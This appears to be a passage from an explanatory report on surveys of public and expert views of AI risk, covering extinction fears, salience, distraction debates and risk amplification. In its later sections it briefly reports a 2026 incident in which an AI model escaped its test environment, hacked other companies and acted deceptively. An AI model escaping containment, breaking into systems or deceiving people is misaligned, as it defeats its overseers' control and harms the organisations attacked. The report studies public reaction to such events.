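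A second regression in the same paper also casts doubt on the idea that experts discount risk. It compares statements instead of people, to see whether each group gives a lower value to developments it considers riskier. The weight of risk was nearly the same for academics (−0.483) and the public (−0.504). Academics disapprove of developments they consider risky about as strongly as the public does, but they see fewer developments as risky and more as useful.

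Neither regression shows what causes what. People who dislike AI in general may rate it as risky and useless because of that dislike. This may be more common among the public. The correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was −0.64 for the public and −0.30 for academics, so the public's ratings look more like a single general feeling about AI.

### Disagreement among experts

Experts differ widely among themselves, which averages don't show. In Pew's survey, 63 percent of male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 36 percent of female experts. The gap was much smaller among the general public, with 22 percent of men and 12 percent of women expecting a positive effect.

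The largest survey of AI researchers found a similar spread of opinion about extinction. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, about 15 percent of those they contacted (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5 percent, but the mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10 percent or more.

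These answers show what researchers thought in 2023. AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, published a reanalysis of the data in December 2024. The journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, from October 2025, compares the answers with those from a smaller wave in 2022. Between the two waves, the mean probability of extremely bad long-run outcomes fell from 14 to 9 percent, even though ChatGPT had come out and researchers had moved their forecasts of human-level AI at least 13 years earlier. So expecting faster progress did not make these researchers more pessimistic.

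Experts in a newer survey were much more pessimistic. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts from several countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after reading one another's reasons. For 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk they judged, the experts' average probability of a catastrophe by late 2030 was above 10 percent if companies and governments carried on as before. The highest figure in the study's list of the most severe risks was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Five risks stayed above 10 percent even if companies and governments took practical precautions.

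"Catastrophe" here included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. The experts may have had the financial threshold in mind for many of the risks, so the results don't show that they expected mass deaths.

The Delphi figures are still hard to reconcile with LEAP's. LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that a major harm event, if one happened by 2050, would come by 2031. Since they gave a 62 percent chance of such an event by 2050, this implies about a 16 percent chance by 2031 of *any* event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The Delphi panel gave a higher chance than that to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone. If its 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be $1-0.9^{18}$, or 85 percent. The risks overlap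 heavily, so the combined chance should be lower, but it can't be below 21.5 percent, the panel's highest figure for a single risk.

The results differ partly because LEAP reports medians and the Delphi study reports means, which a few very high answers can raise. LEAP's question also didn't count intangible harms, and the two panels may contain different kinds of experts. An article that cites "experts" on the risk of an AI catastrophe should name the panel and give the survey's definition of catastrophe.

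### Expecting both benefit and disaster

LEAP's superforecasters were the group most likely to expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States, and they also gave the highest probability of a major harm event. About 70 percent expected a positive effect. Their median probability for the harm event was also 70 percent, so at least half put it at 70 percent or more. If the same people answered both waves, at least 20 percent held both views.

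The two views are consistent because the questions measure different things. Suppose AI saves 5,000 lives a year by improving medical diagnosis, and an AI error in a power grid kills 200 people once in 20 years. Over those 20 years, the major harm event has happened, but AI has still saved almost 100,000 more people than it has killed. A person could also expect no major accident but think AI will make life worse through lost jobs and loneliness. That would fit the public's answers, which combine a gloomy outlook with a fairly low estimate of the chance of a disaster.

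This reasoning works less well for extinction, which would leave no later generations to benefit. But people who see a risk of extinction can still think a good outcome is more likely. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 68 percent thought the long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at every task were more likely to be good than bad. Of these optimists, 48 percent, or about a third of all the researchers, still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

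Such a researcher doesn't necessarily favour building the technology quickly. Someone who sees an 80 percent chance of a good future and a 5 percent chance of extinction expects things to go well, but may still think the risk unacceptable. Pew's experts who predict a positive effect are likewise saying what they expect, which tells us little about how much risk they would accept.

### Explaining the gaps

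How a question is asked strongly affects people's estimates of rare disasters. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events. Wording also affects AI specialists' answers. Those asked about extinction caused by humans' inability to control AI gave a median estimate of 10 percent, while those asked about extinction from AI advances in general gave 5 percent. The first outcome is a special case of the second, so it can't be more probable.

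Complicated questions can also mislead the people who report the answers. A LEAP question from 2025 asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. The institute's report at first presented the average answer, 23 percent, as the probability that experts gave to rapid progress. titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, showed why the two differ. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 23 percent chance, and expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 percent to choose it even if it doesn't. The panellist should then answer

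$$0.23\times0.90+0.77\times0.20\approx0.36$$

or 36 percent. At least one superforecaster admitted to having misread the question. The institute corrected its report but maintained that the main findings were unaffected. The question about major harm events is much simpler, and all three groups answered it, so wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 27 points.

The results also depend on which experts are surveyed. Kestin and Soares adapted their main question from the survey of AI researchers, and their Harvard audience gave an average of 50.5 percent before the talk, compared with the researchers' 16.2 percent. The difference may partly reflect worried people being more likely to attend a talk about AI risk and hopeful people being more likely to choose a career in AI. Pew's experts were mostly men, and its results allow a partial check on how much that mattered. If half had been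 women, and men and women had answered as they did, about 50 percent of the experts would have expected a positive effect instead of 56 percent, which is still more than 30 points above the public.

Self-interest probably explains some of the difference in outlook. Seventy-six percent of the experts Pew surveyed thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24 percent of the public. Both groups could be right, since the same system might raise an AI engineer's pay and put a translator out of work. Experts' views also seem to depend on where they work. Sixty percent of university experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of experts at private companies. But people who distrust companies may choose not to work for them.

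Self-interest can't be the main reason why LEAP's experts differ from its public. The experts put the chance of a serious accident far higher than the public did, whereas people defending their industry should play down that risk too. Superforecasters, who qualify by predicting accurately rather than by working in AI, were more hopeful than the experts about AI's overall effect and more pessimistic about accidents.

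Differences in values are harder to measure, but a few of the German ratings show them clearly. Neither group saw much risk in AI creating valuable works of art that people trade for money, but the academics rated its benefit at +4.0 and the public at −37.6. Learning more about how image generators work would probably not settle that disagreement, because it is about what art is for. Since perceived benefit accounts for most of the gap in overall value, disagreements like this may matter more than disagreements about danger.

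In 2023, 55 percent of AI researchers thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Some of the German answers support this view. The public rated it far more likely than the academics did that AI would become conscious or omniscient within ten years. But Brauner and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee and others in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as more risky. Other studies they review link familiarity with greater trust.

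Knowledge better explains the gap over accidents. The public expected AI to improve more slowly than the experts did, and people who don't expect powerful systems have less reason to expect large-scale failures from them. If this is right, learning more about AI could make people both more hopeful about its usefulness and more worried about accidents.

Experts' forecasts of AI progress also change from year to year and with the wording of the question, which limits how far their judgement can serve as the standard. In the 2022 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, the date was 2047. Researchers asked that year about every occupation instead of every task gave 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same.

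## Why everyday worries outrank the fear of extinction

People who think AI will probably end humanity seldom treat AI as a political priority. The Argument, an American online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. Twenty-five percent of all respondents thought extinction likely and did not name AI.

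An issue's salience is how high it ranks among the things a person thinks about or votes on. AI had hardly more salience for voters who expected extinction than for everyone else. Among those who thought extinction likely, the share who named AI was

$$\frac{27-25}{27}\approx 7\%$$

Among the other 73 percent of voters, the share was 4 in 73, or about 5 percent. Because the published figures are rounded, the 7 percent could be anywhere from 4 to 11 percent. The magazine's headline says these voters "don't care", which goes too far because a voter whose third-biggest issue was AI had no way to say so.

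Pollsters who let people rate every issue get higher figures. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44 percent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in the November 2026 congressional elections. AI still ranked eleventh out of 16 issues, far behind the economy at 84 percent. The hacking incidents became public between the two polls, but the questions differ too much to show whether AI became more important to people.

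AI ranked higher when Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their concerns for the next five years. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns, and it ranked ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry (GZERO Media, 2026). Job losses, loss of human control and misuse were among the most common fears about AI. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, while Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

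### Why expecting extinction doesn't make it a priority

Voters probably rank extinction below everyday worries partly because it seems far off. Someone who expects it in 300 years has little reason to rank it above the cost of living, and Americans in 2023 thought the end of the human race far more likely within a millennium than within a decade. Distant dangers can still matter to voters, though. In Pew's October survey, 66 percent of people backing Democratic candidates called environment and climate policy very important, compared with 54 percent for AI, although the worst effects of climate change may be decades away. But voters have already lived through heatwaves and wildfires, and nothing comparable has happened with AI.

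Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with The Argument's editor, explain the low ranking in this way. They argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Several surveys show that people worry less about themselves than about society:

- In the March 2026 survey in which 70 percent of Americans expected fewer jobs, the Quinnipiac University Poll also found that only 30 percent of people with a job were very or somewhat concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete. Forty-eight percent were not concerned at all.
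- In October 2026, 57 percent of Americans told ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos that AI was bad for society, and 49 percent that it was bad for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.
- Travis M., in *Study Report*, describes a survey of 403 Americans by the website Clearer Thinking in October 2025. Forty-three percent were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and 2.4 percent were more concerned about their own lives.

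Voters also react strongly to the parts of AI they can see. Pew found that 61 percent dislike political leaders who support building data centres nearby, while 8 percent like such leaders. People who opposed a local data centre mostly cited electricity costs, water use and noise, as Birnbaum (2026) reports in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*.

This explanation works better for jobs than for extinction. Extinction would kill everyone, so nobody can consistently expect it soon and also expect to be unaffected. People who think extinction is likely but feel no personal danger must either expect it after their lifetimes or not have thought their answer through.

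Some people may feel helpless. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who brought up *The Terminator* when a reporter asked him about AI, then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Voters who want action may also see nobody to vote for. In the ABC poll, 49 percent trusted neither party to handle AI. But in the survey Theusch was interviewed for, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. So most people don't seem to think the problem is hopeless, though they may doubt that their own vote will help.

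Many people who told The Argument that extinction was likely may also not have firmly believed it. The nearly equal shares naming AI as a top issue, 7 and 5 percent, fit this explanation, as does the earlier finding that Americans endorsed predictions that contradict each other. But the shares would also be nearly equal if people sincerely believed extinction was likely and felt helpless to stop it. A pollster could learn more by asking those who call extinction likely when they expect it and whether governments could prevent it. If people who expected it soon and thought it preventable still didn't name AI as a top issue, weak belief would be the best explanation left.

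The 6 percent may also understate how much AI affects votes. In a June 2026 poll, many people worried about AI taking jobs in their own household (Lange and Rozen, 2026, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work*). In a survey of 18- to 34-year-olds, 27 percent believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI, although *Youth poll* (Axios, 2026) notes that research suggests the real share is smaller. A voter with that experience might well name the economy as a top issue instead of AI.

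### What people worry about most

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the longest-running American series on concern about AI. Pew asks people how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel, so the series measures general unease rather than fear of any particular harm.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
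| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| *More concerned, ages 18–29* | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| *More concerned, ages 50–64* | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |

Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new. The overall figure has hardly moved since then because changes among age groups cancelled out. Concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. The latest survey ended on 28 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face.

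Americans' expectations about jobs kept worsening after 2023. In 2024, 64 percent told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and in June 2026, 71 percent did. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61 to 73 percent. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (May 2026) reported that six in ten people in the United Kingdom thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created, and one in five thought it would cause civil unrest.

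For the ABC poll, Ipsos interviewed 2,545 adults from a randomly recruited panel between 9 and 13 October 2026. It asked about several possible consequences of the growth of AI, so worries about jobs and extinction can be compared directly.

| Possible consequence | Americans who saw a "high risk" |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
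| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Extinction came last by a wide margin, though a third of Americans still saw a high risk of it. About as many (34 percent) saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier. Majorities of both parties saw a high risk of hacking, while 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The hacking item doesn't specify whether a person is directing the AI, so it covers both ordinary cybercrime and attacks like the one on Hugging Face.

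Jobs aren't always the biggest everyday worry. In August 2025, 77 percent of Americans worried that people could use AI to stir up political chaos, and 71 percent worried that it would put too many people out of work permanently, according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025). Two thirds worried that people would abandon human relationships for AI companions. In April 2026, voters were more negative about AI's effect on privacy than about its effect on jobs. Balara's *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (2026) reports that 63 percent thought AI hurts privacy and 13 percent thought it helps, compared with 56 and 21 percent for job creation in the United States.

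Clearer Thinking's study compared the most worries, asking participants to rate their concern about 16 possible problems, shown in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and manipulation, authoritarian control, and job loss. Superintelligence ranked thirteenth, just ahead of low-quality AI content and relationships with chatbots. The possible suffering of AI systems ranked last by a wide margin.

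The exact ranks are uncertain because the survey had only 403 volunteers from an online recruitment site, and the margins of error of neighbouring items often overlapped. Travis M. concludes that the top three worries clearly stood apart from most of the others, but superintelligence belonged to a broad middle group with similar scores. Even in that group, the average was above 2, or "somewhat concerned". The description of superintelligence mentioned possible harm to humanity, but not extinction specifically.

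A random half of the participants also read longer descriptions with examples. The one for superintelligence ended with a warning that an out-of-control AI "could mean the end of all life on earth". Across the 16 problems, the longer descriptions raised average concern by only 0.14 points, which could easily be due to chance. So extinction probably doesn't rank low merely because pollsters describe it too briefly.

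People who worried about one of the 16 problems tended to worry about the others too. The average correlation between two worries was 0.48, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Everyday worries therefore outrank the fear of superintelligence mostly because the same people have both worries but worry more about everyday problems. There is no sign in the data that the public is split between people who fear scams and people who fear superintelligence.

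One result in the Associated Press and NORC poll doesn't fit the usual pattern of everyday worries ranking first. About as many Americans wanted the government to prioritise human control of AI as wanted it to prioritise protecting workers. Some may have been thinking of a rogue superintelligence, but others may only have wanted a doctor to check an AI's diagnosis.

### Fear of other people

Three of the four highest-ranked worries in Clearer Thinking's results involve people using AI against other people. Surveys that directly compare misuse with autonomous harm also find that people worry more about misuse. In September 2026, 52 percent of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll chose misuse as the greater worry and 33 percent chose autonomous agents, and CBS News found the same order without making people choose between the two.

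Both polls followed two months of news about AI agents breaking into companies without being told to. One likely reason people still feared misuse more than autonomous AI is that they already know criminals and hostile governments exist. Fearing an autonomous AI also requires believing that software can do serious damage nobody asked for. Less than a year earlier, many Americans still thought generative AI could only do what humans told it to do.

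People worry about misuse and also expect it. According to Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025), nearly nine in ten Americans thought foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, and 43 percent thought it very likely. But an AI-assisted attack could be anything from a fake video to a war, so this prediction is easy to agree with.

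When Quinnipiac asked people to choose between two concerns about AI, 52 percent feared autonomous harm less than the other option, though they may still take it seriously. Both options mention harm to humanity, so the result doesn't show that these people prefer to worry about smaller dangers.

Whichever danger they had in mind, more people wanted AI companies to slow down than to stop. In a Quinnipiac poll, 47 percent said American companies should slow down, and 30 percent said they should stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Quinnipiac may have found more support for stopping because it asked about a pause.

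In the CBS poll, most people also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, and most expected medical and scientific breakthroughs. The United States would struggle to slow down and still outpace China unless China slowed down too. Another poll that month, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, made people choose. Seventy-three percent thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 percent thought it more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world.

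### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics of the extinction warnings think that a speculative disaster takes up the limited attention that the public and its leaders can give to AI, which should go to biased algorithms, fraud and surveillance. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that took this position and called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. Britain's House of Lords said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

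*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down one version of the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from the real harms AI causes today. In this version, such talk increases hype and investment in AI, and by doing so distracts from those harms. Both steps are open to doubt. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, and probably for much of the talk of extinction too. More investment also doesn't necessarily make anyone less concerned about present harms. The paper does accept that technology executives could distract from those harms by resisting regulation while promoting self-regulation, but that counts against talk of extinction only if such talk helped them do it.

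Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract ordinary readers from those harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

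In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening passages about existential threats from AI. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. If the critics are right, people who read about existential threats should give immediate harms lower ratings than the control group does.

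The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating. The P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual threshold of 0.05, three or four of those would pass by chance even if no headline had any effect.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
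|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
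| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential disaster. Six of the seven ratings of immediate harm also rose, though only one increase was statistically significant. If anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about AI in general, which fits the correlations in Clearer Thinking's study.

The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the 0.05 significance threshold. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Its unadjusted P value was 0.45, which implies a 95 percent range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points. This makes a large distraction effect unlikely, but a small one remains possible because a simple average of the two impact results is still a drop of about 0.15 points.

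Participants in the third experiment also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read, yet they rated the impact of the two about equally. The scale stopped at 10, so some people may have given both a high score even if they thought one was far worse. Others may not have taken the existential outcomes literally. People seem to rank extinction low mainly because they doubt it will happen, not because they have weighed how bad it would be.

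Five headlines are little exposure compared with years of news coverage. Participants could also raise one rating without lowering another, whereas a newspaper that prints one more story about extinction may have to drop one about fraud. A stricter test would have people divide a fixed sum of money between the two problems.

Many critics are mainly worried about institutions, which these experiments didn't study. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they don't show what happens to public agendas, research funding or regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make well-documented social and environmental harms less visible. A few officials and funders could neglect those harms even if the public still worried about them.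 To find out whether this happens, researchers would need to follow budgets and legislation over time, for example by checking whether funding for work on algorithmic bias fell after the extinction statement of May 2023.

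## Whether news of an AI incident changes belief in the larger danger

Jain and Yank-Jacobs argued that AI's gravest danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects. If so, news that AI agents had broken into a company should have made the danger easier to believe in. Focus groups in August 2026 suggest that such news can have this effect, at least when people hear it as part of an argument. National polls show no clear jump in belief after the incident. By September, many more liberals feared that AI would end humanity than in 2023, while conservatives' fear had hardly changed. Much of that gap probably appeared before July.

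### From a small accident to a larger danger

An AI incident can change someone's view of AI only if journalists report it and the person hears about it. The person must also connect it to a danger they had thought imaginary, such as machines that escape human control, and judge that danger more likely than before. Many people never hear of the incident, and some who do will blame criminals or careless engineers instead.

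Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, shows how large the final change should be. If $D$ is the danger and $E$ is the incident, then

$$\frac{P(D\mid E)}{P(\text{not }D\mid E)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not }D)}\times\frac{P(E\mid D)}{P(E\mid\text{not }D)}$$

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will one day escape human control, which is odds of 1 to 9. They think an attack like the one on Hugging Face is three times as likely in a world where AI will escape as in one where it won't. After such an attack, their odds should rise to 3 to 9, a chance of 25 percent. Someone who thinks careless testing would produce such attacks in either world should hardly change their estimate. Few people do this calculation, but it shows how two reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same news.

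Risk researchers use a related idea called signal value, which is how much people infer from an accident about the danger of a whole technology, apart from the damage it did. The psychologist Paul Slovic discussed it in *Perception of Risk* (1987). Slides from Decision Research, where he worked, describe it as the perception that an event gives new information about the likelihood of similar or worse accidents.

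Kasperson, Renn and colleagues wrote in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) that a train wreck that kills many people may cause little wider alarm, because the public thinks it understands trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor may cause great alarm if people conclude that nobody fully understands or controls the technology, since worse accidents would then be likely. Their example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, which led to stricter regulation and more public opposition to nuclear power, although the researchers expected its radiation to kill nobody.

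The attack on Hugging Face had the features of an event with high signal value. It did limited damage, few people understand AI agents, and the company running the agents in the attack had lost control of them. The theory of signal value therefore predicts that people who hear about the attack will become much more worried about AI than the stolen data alone would justify.

Slovic's idea is one part of a broader framework called the social amplification of risk. The framework describes how a society can make a risk seem larger or smaller as information about it passes through scientists, journalists, campaigners, officials and friends. Each of them passes on only some of the facts and adds an interpretation. Kasperson and colleagues named four features of the information that can increase alarm: how much of it there is, how much experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what images it calls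 to mind. People then interpret the information through their own values and social groups. When a risk becomes an issue in a political campaign, views tend to polarise, and people can hold to their side's interpretation even when new information conflicts with it.

The two ideas lead to different expectations about the summer of 2026. Signal value alone suggests that fear should rise among most people who hear about the attack and take it as a sign of poor control. Social amplification suggests that the response should also depend on who passes on the news and on the listener's political side. Fear could even fall in some groups, since the framework also covers risks that people play down, such as smoking or radon gas in homes.

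That flexibility makes the broader framework hard to refute, because a rise, a fall or no change would all fit it. Kasperson and colleagues presented it as an early framework rather than a finished theory, and left open whether it would ever predict particular public reactions. The narrower claim, that hearing about an incident makes people judge the larger danger more likely, is easier to test.

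### Two rounds of focus groups

The most direct evidence comes from Engagious, a consultancy that tests political messages. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first round took place on 28 and 29 July 2026 and the second on 13 and 20 August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while they listen to a speech to show which passages they like.

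The speech argued for regulating AI. It covered present problems such as job losses, data centres and harm to children, then possible catastrophes, then six policies. One policy would have the Department of Energy test AI systems for risks, and another would require companies to have a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. In the July version, its main reason for worrying about catastrophes was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Participants supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophes.

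For the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and concludes that the new version worked with men and women of both ideologies. People who would have dismissed the catastrophes as scaremongering now had a real case to consider.

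This fits the proposed mechanism well. It also suggests why an incident might persuade people who aren't persuaded by warnings. Someone who thinks executives' warnings are self-serving can ignore them, but an attack on another company is harder to dismiss as publicity.

Participants in August also brought up films and television series, including *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot* and *Star Trek*. Engagious suggests that the August speech may have prompted these references, because it acknowledged that the risks sounded like "science fiction" and "Hollywood". So the groups don't show that people think of *The Terminator* unprompted when they hear about a rogue agent. Participants may also have used familiar stories to make sense of an unfamiliar event, which would fit the earlier evidence that films affect how people picture AI more than what they think of it.

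The groups also can't show how large the effect was, or even that the account of the attack caused it. No comparison group heard the old speech in August, and the firm had changed other passages too. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Listeners who liked the new passage may have been more receptive to everything after it. Focus groups are small, their members don't represent the country, and the summary gives no dial scores. The firm was looking for a message that would win support for regulation, so it had an interest in finding that the speech was persuasive.

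Outside events also complicate the comparison. On 21 July, a week before the first round, OpenAI announced its part in the attack, so people in either round could have known about it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own cases between the rounds, so participants in August may have heard more about rogue agents from the news, even if most did not know the name Hugging Face.

Engagious was mainly testing whether the danger seemed plausible. Someone who goes from thinking a catastrophe is impossible to giving it a 2 percent chance has become more open to the argument, but still doesn't expect one. The firm's conclusions are also about people's reactions on the day, and nobody knows whether the participants were still worried a month later.

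### The same questions before and after

If news of the attack changed many people's minds, more people should have given worried answers to the same poll question afterwards. Three American poll series allow at least part of that comparison. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and September 2026. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked in March and September 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Reuters and Ipsos have asked since March whether AI is having a negative impact on society, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent* reports the latest results.

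| Answer | Group | Earlier | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov) | Liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% |
| | Conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | All adults | 55% (March 2026) | 53% |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | All adults | 36% (August 2026) | 39% |

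The 19-point rise among liberals is by far the largest change, but the two measurements are about three years apart. The public knew about the attack for only the last two months of that period, so the rise could have happened almost entirely before July.

National polls show that this fear can change without an incident of that kind. On 3 April 2023, 46 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, according to YouGov (2023). In another YouGov (2023) poll that November, the figure was 43 percent. The Center for AI Safety had published its statement on extinction between the two polls, yet concern had if anything fallen. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36 percent in a late 2024 survey with very similar wording. By the beginning of April 2026, YouGov found that the figure was back up to 45 percent. That 9-point rise is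 too large to be sampling error alone, and it came more than three months before anyone outside the companies knew of the break-ins.

Liberals and conservatives were also moving apart before July, at least in their general attitude to AI. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) reports that the share of liberal Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 45 percent in 2023 to 63 percent in June 2026. Among conservative Republicans, the share fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties changed little. The 18-point rise among liberal Democrats is close to the 19-point rise YouGov found among liberals, though Pew's question was not about extinction.

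A rough calculation suggests how little the summer may have added. In early April 2026, 52 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. The published results don't separate liberals from other Democrats. In Pew's June survey, however, liberal Democrats were 7 points more likely than Democrats as a whole to be more concerned than excited. If the same gap applied to the fear of extinction, the figure for liberal Democrats in April would have been

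$$52+7=59\%$$

compared with 61 percent of liberals in September. The April result for Democrats has a margin of error of more than 6 points, and the 7-point adjustment is a guess. A real rise of several points over the summer is therefore possible, but there is no good evidence that most of the 19 points came from it.

The steady figure for conservatives is ambiguous too. Their fear of extinction could have fallen along with their general concern about AI, then risen back to its 2023 level because of the attack. A comparison between 2023 and September 2026 would not show that effect.

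Quinnipiac's two polls are much closer together, and the 2-point fall between them is well within the margin of error. Birnbaum reports that the share expecting more harm than good had already risen by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. The summer's news is therefore unlikely to have greatly worsened people's expectations for their own daily lives. The polls are a weak test of belief in the larger danger, though, because someone can decide that AI might escape human control and still expect it to be useful for writing emails.

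The Reuters/Ipsos question covers AI's present effect on society, so it doesn't measure expectations of a catastrophe either. If the August sample was about as large as September's 1,277, the 3-point difference has a margin of error of nearly 4 points. The August poll also came after OpenAI's announcement, so comparing it with September's leaves out any immediate reaction to the attack but includes reactions to the fuller reports and the resignations that followed.

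Polls can easily miss an effect that reaches only part of the population. Suppose that 30 percent of Americans had heard of the attack by August, and that the news made 10 in every 100 of them newly concerned about extinction. The national figure would then rise by

$$0.30\times10=3\text{ points}$$

Two polls of 1,000 people could not reliably detect that. The 30 percent is only an illustration, but the focus groups suggest that awareness was low at the time. National results could therefore be flat even if the effect on informed people was strong.

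### Other reasons for the September results

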